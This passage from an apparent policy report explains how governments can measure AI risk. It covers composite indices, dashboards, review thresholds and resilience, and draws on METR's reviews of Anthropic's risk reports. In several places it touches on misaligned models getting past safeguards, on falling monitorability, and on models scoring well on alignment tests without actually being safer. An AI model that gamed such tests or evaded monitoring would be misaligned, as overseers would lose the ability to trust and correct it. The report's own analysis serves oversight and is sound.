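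A government may be able to reduce this kind of herding without finding more suppliers. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), researchers gave groups of nine agents up to eight jobs to complete. Groups using OpenAI's Sol model completed 6.0 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent saw a different number in its instructions, and fell to 5.1 when all nine saw the same number. Gemini's agents also did best with different numbers, while Claude Haiku's always made the same choice.

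The agents' choices added up to almost the same totals whether the numbers within a group were the same or different. For Sol, 160 of 216 agents chose the more popular option in one case and 158 in the other. But the choices were distributed differently among the groups, so national totals of what agents do could hide a serious coordination problem.

### How the other indicators affect each other

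Greater robustness usually prevents accidents, but it can also lead people to check less carefully. Suppose a program makes errors in 5% of benefit decisions and staff catch 80% of them, so 1% of claimants get a wrong decision. A better version errs in only 2% of decisions, but staff trust it more and catch only 30% of the errors. Now 1.4% of claimants get a wrong decision. The supplier's tests would show a large improvement, so the ministry also has to count the errors that remain after staff have checked. If staff lose the skill to decide cases by hand, as doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have lost some of theirs, a breakdown will also do more damage.

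Interpretability can help officials predict failures that no test has covered. If a model recognises a disease from the label that one hospital prints on its scans, anyone who discovers this will know that it will fail at other hospitals. But efforts to improve a model's behaviour can make it harder to understand, as Google's penalty for shortcuts did. Test scores may also rise while monitorability falls. A ministry shouldn't assume that higher scores make up for lower monitorability, because it is likely to give a more capable model more important work.

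Decentralisation has mixed effects on interpretability. Any research group with enough computing power can examine an open-weight model, and one group may find a flaw that another missed. But people produce thousands of adapted versions of such models, and an explanation of the original may not hold for all of them.

Decentralisation also scatters the records that researchers need to detect unintended consequences, but it can make the causes easier to identify. If regions use different models and complaints rise only where one of them is in use, officials know to investigate that model first. They cannot make this comparison if every region adopts the same model on the same day.

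Understanding why a system caused harm helps its developer fix the cause instead of blocking one symptom. But explanations can also cause harm, for instance if a fluent but false one persuades a caseworker to accept a bad decision. Closer monitoring can expose private conversations, so a higher monitorability score does not automatically justify the loss of privacy, particularly for a chatbot that people talk to about their medical or family problems.

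### The reasons behind a reassuring result

Two systems can get the same result for different reasons, and the reason affects how long the result will last. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

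Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about what the company's models can do covertly, how likely they are to be misaligned, and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Keeping these claims separate is useful because two models with the same overall risk can have successors with very different risks. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing it, be misaligned, and get past the safeguards. If the chances are 1%, 50% and 40%, the overall risk is 0.2%. Another company's model might have chances of 50%, 1% and 40%, which also multiply to 0.2%. If both companies' next models are certain to be capable enough, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 20% for the first company but only 0.4% for the second.

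If a risk is low only because models have limited capabilities, it may not stay low for long. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. A regulator might therefore not know when the risk was no longer low.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether a model scores well on alignment tests because training made it safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. Companies would have to reveal more about their training to settle this.

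METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more of the company's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public unable to check METR's conclusion.

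Officials who record that a risk is low should also record why, and what would change the assessment. "Low because current models can't carry out the attack, to be reviewed at the next major release" is much more useful than a green rating on a chart.

### Combining everything into one score

A composite index combines several indicators into one number. This makes countries easy to rank, but the ranking can depend on choices that few readers notice. Suppose two countries have scores from 0 to 1 for robustness, decentralisation and how quickly developers detect incidents. Country A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, while Country B scores 0.65 on all three.

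| Method | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.667 | 0.650 |
| Arithmetic mean with 40% of the weight on detection | 0.620 | 0.650 |
| Geometric mean | 0.545 | 0.650 |
| Lowest score | 0.200 | 0.650 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three, so A's strengths make up for its slow detection of incidents. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together:

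geometric mean = (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/3) = 0.545

It penalises a very low score more heavily, so B ranks higher. But B can also rank higher on an arithmetic mean with slightly different weights. The two countries tie when detection has a weight of about 36% (0.25/0.7), so moving less than three percentage points of weight from the other indicators to detection reverses the ranking. Hardly anyone could give a good reason for preferring 33% to 36%.

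The ranking also depends on how each indicator is scaled. Suppose detecting an incident immediately scores 1 and taking ten days scores 0. A's developers take eight days and B's take three and a half. If the analyst sets the bottom of the scale at 20 days instead, A's detection score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and B's from 0.65 to 0.825. A then scores higher even on the geometric mean, by 0.786 to 0.704, although neither country has changed. The analyst also had to assume that more decentralisation is always better, which people dispute.

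A single score does attract public attention, and it forces the people who calculate it to state their weights, whereas a minister who weighs the evidence privately doesn't have to. Anyone who publishes an index should also publish the separate scores and the range of weights for which the ranking holds. The ranking is informative if the same country stays on top under every reasonable choice of weights, but in the example the top country changes with the weights.

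### What existing indices measure

The best-known indices of responsible AI mostly score government action on AI rather than AI's effects on people. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries out of 100, using more than 68,000 pieces of data. The scores reflect whether governments have adopted policies on subjects such as labour, safety and public services, whether those policies are binding, and whether anyone is carrying them out. A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk.

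The average score was about 35. Of the 135 governments, 126 had made some commitment to responsible AI, but there was evidence of implementation for only 55% of active policy frameworks. Governments were much more likely to promote AI literacy (106 countries) than to protect workers (39) or set up independent oversight bodies (28). A total score would hide these gaps.

Adams and colleagues say they don't assess individual AI systems or companies. A country could therefore raise its score by passing and enforcing a good law before the law had helped anyone. Another country might have few rules but also few harms, because it has little AI. The data also end in September 2025, before the agent break-ins of 2026 and the policies that followed.

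The OECD.AI Index has a similar focus. The OECD says the index assesses countries' progress in implementing its own recommendation on AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores only what the policies of seven countries and the European Union provide on paper, not enforcement or results. It ties each score to the legal provision that supports it, so that critics can check the judgement, and keeps the benefits of AI separate from protection against its risks.

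Measures of human flourishing track results much more directly. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose tracking physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being using both surveys and records. Their "return on flourishing" compares the improvement an AI system causes with its costs, its risks and what else the money could have achieved. They also want limits on losses, so that higher incomes, for example, couldn't offset a serious decline in health or severe harm to one group.

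Ruan and colleagues cite a three-week trial in which people assigned to a more flattering chatbot became less satisfied with meeting others in person. A survey that measured only loneliness might have missed this. But the framework has not been tested in the field, and its weights aren't based on data. To calculate the return, researchers would also need to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

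A government could use both policy indices and measures of people's outcomes. If a policy index improves but people's outcomes don't, the policy may be ineffective, may need more time, or may address the wrong problem. Averaging the two measures would hide this disagreement.

### Deciding without a total

The simplest alternative to an index is a dashboard that shows the indicators separately. Each figure would need a unit, a date, a margin of error and the number of people or uses it covers. Politicians can quote whichever figure suits them, but an independent statistics office could reduce this problem by choosing the indicators in advance and publishing them all on a fixed date.

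A dashboard only shows results, so a government might add thresholds that trigger a review. The threshold for each indicator can depend on the harm involved, and a good result on another indicator can't cancel the review. For instance, if more than 2% of benefit decisions were wrong, the ministry would have to investigate within a month, however much money the system was saving.

Thresholds also produce false alarms. If a government tracks 12 unrelated indicators and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by luck in any quarter, each quarter has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring an indicator to cross its threshold in two consecutive quarters cuts this to about 3%, but delays the response by three months. That delay is acceptable for a gradual fall in user satisfaction, but not for evidence that a model can help make a weapon, where a single credible result should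 be enough to prompt a response.

Someone outside an AI company should help decide when its models have crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. Anthropic also changed some of its thresholds between one risk report and the next. New evidence can justify such a change, but commercial pressure gives a company a reason to judge a threshold too strict as its models approach it.

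Crossing a threshold should also have a consequence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a dispute over Anthropic's revised safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic, objected that the policy had dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility. A government could keep some flexibility by requiring a review whenever a system crosses a threshold but leaving the outcome open, provided the reviewers must publish their reasons for letting a system continue.

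For rare disasters, there may be no useful indicator to set a threshold for. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. An estimate of the damage can help even if nobody knows the probability. Suppose an AI failure in the payment system would cost £10 billion, and a backup costing £20 million a year would halve the damage. The backup pays for itself if the annual chance of failure is above 0.4% (£20 million/£5 billion). Officials then need only judge whether the chance is above or below 0.4%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

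*A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, written with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, recommends building resilience when probabilities are unknown. According to an article published by the OECD, this means reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to adapt. A benefits ministry could apply Collingridge's advice by signing short contracts and keeping staff who can work by hand. It could also prevent an agent in one office from changing records in another. These precautions would help whether the cause was an attack, a supplier's bankruptcy or an unforeseen fault.

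Resilience costs money every year and looks like waste in years when nothing goes wrong, so ministries are tempted to cut it. They can guard against this by testing their resilience, for example by switching off the AI system for a day and counting how many urgent payments still arrive on time. Resilience does less for harms that can't be undone, so releasing a potentially dangerous open-weight model needs stricter rules than using AI in a benefits office.
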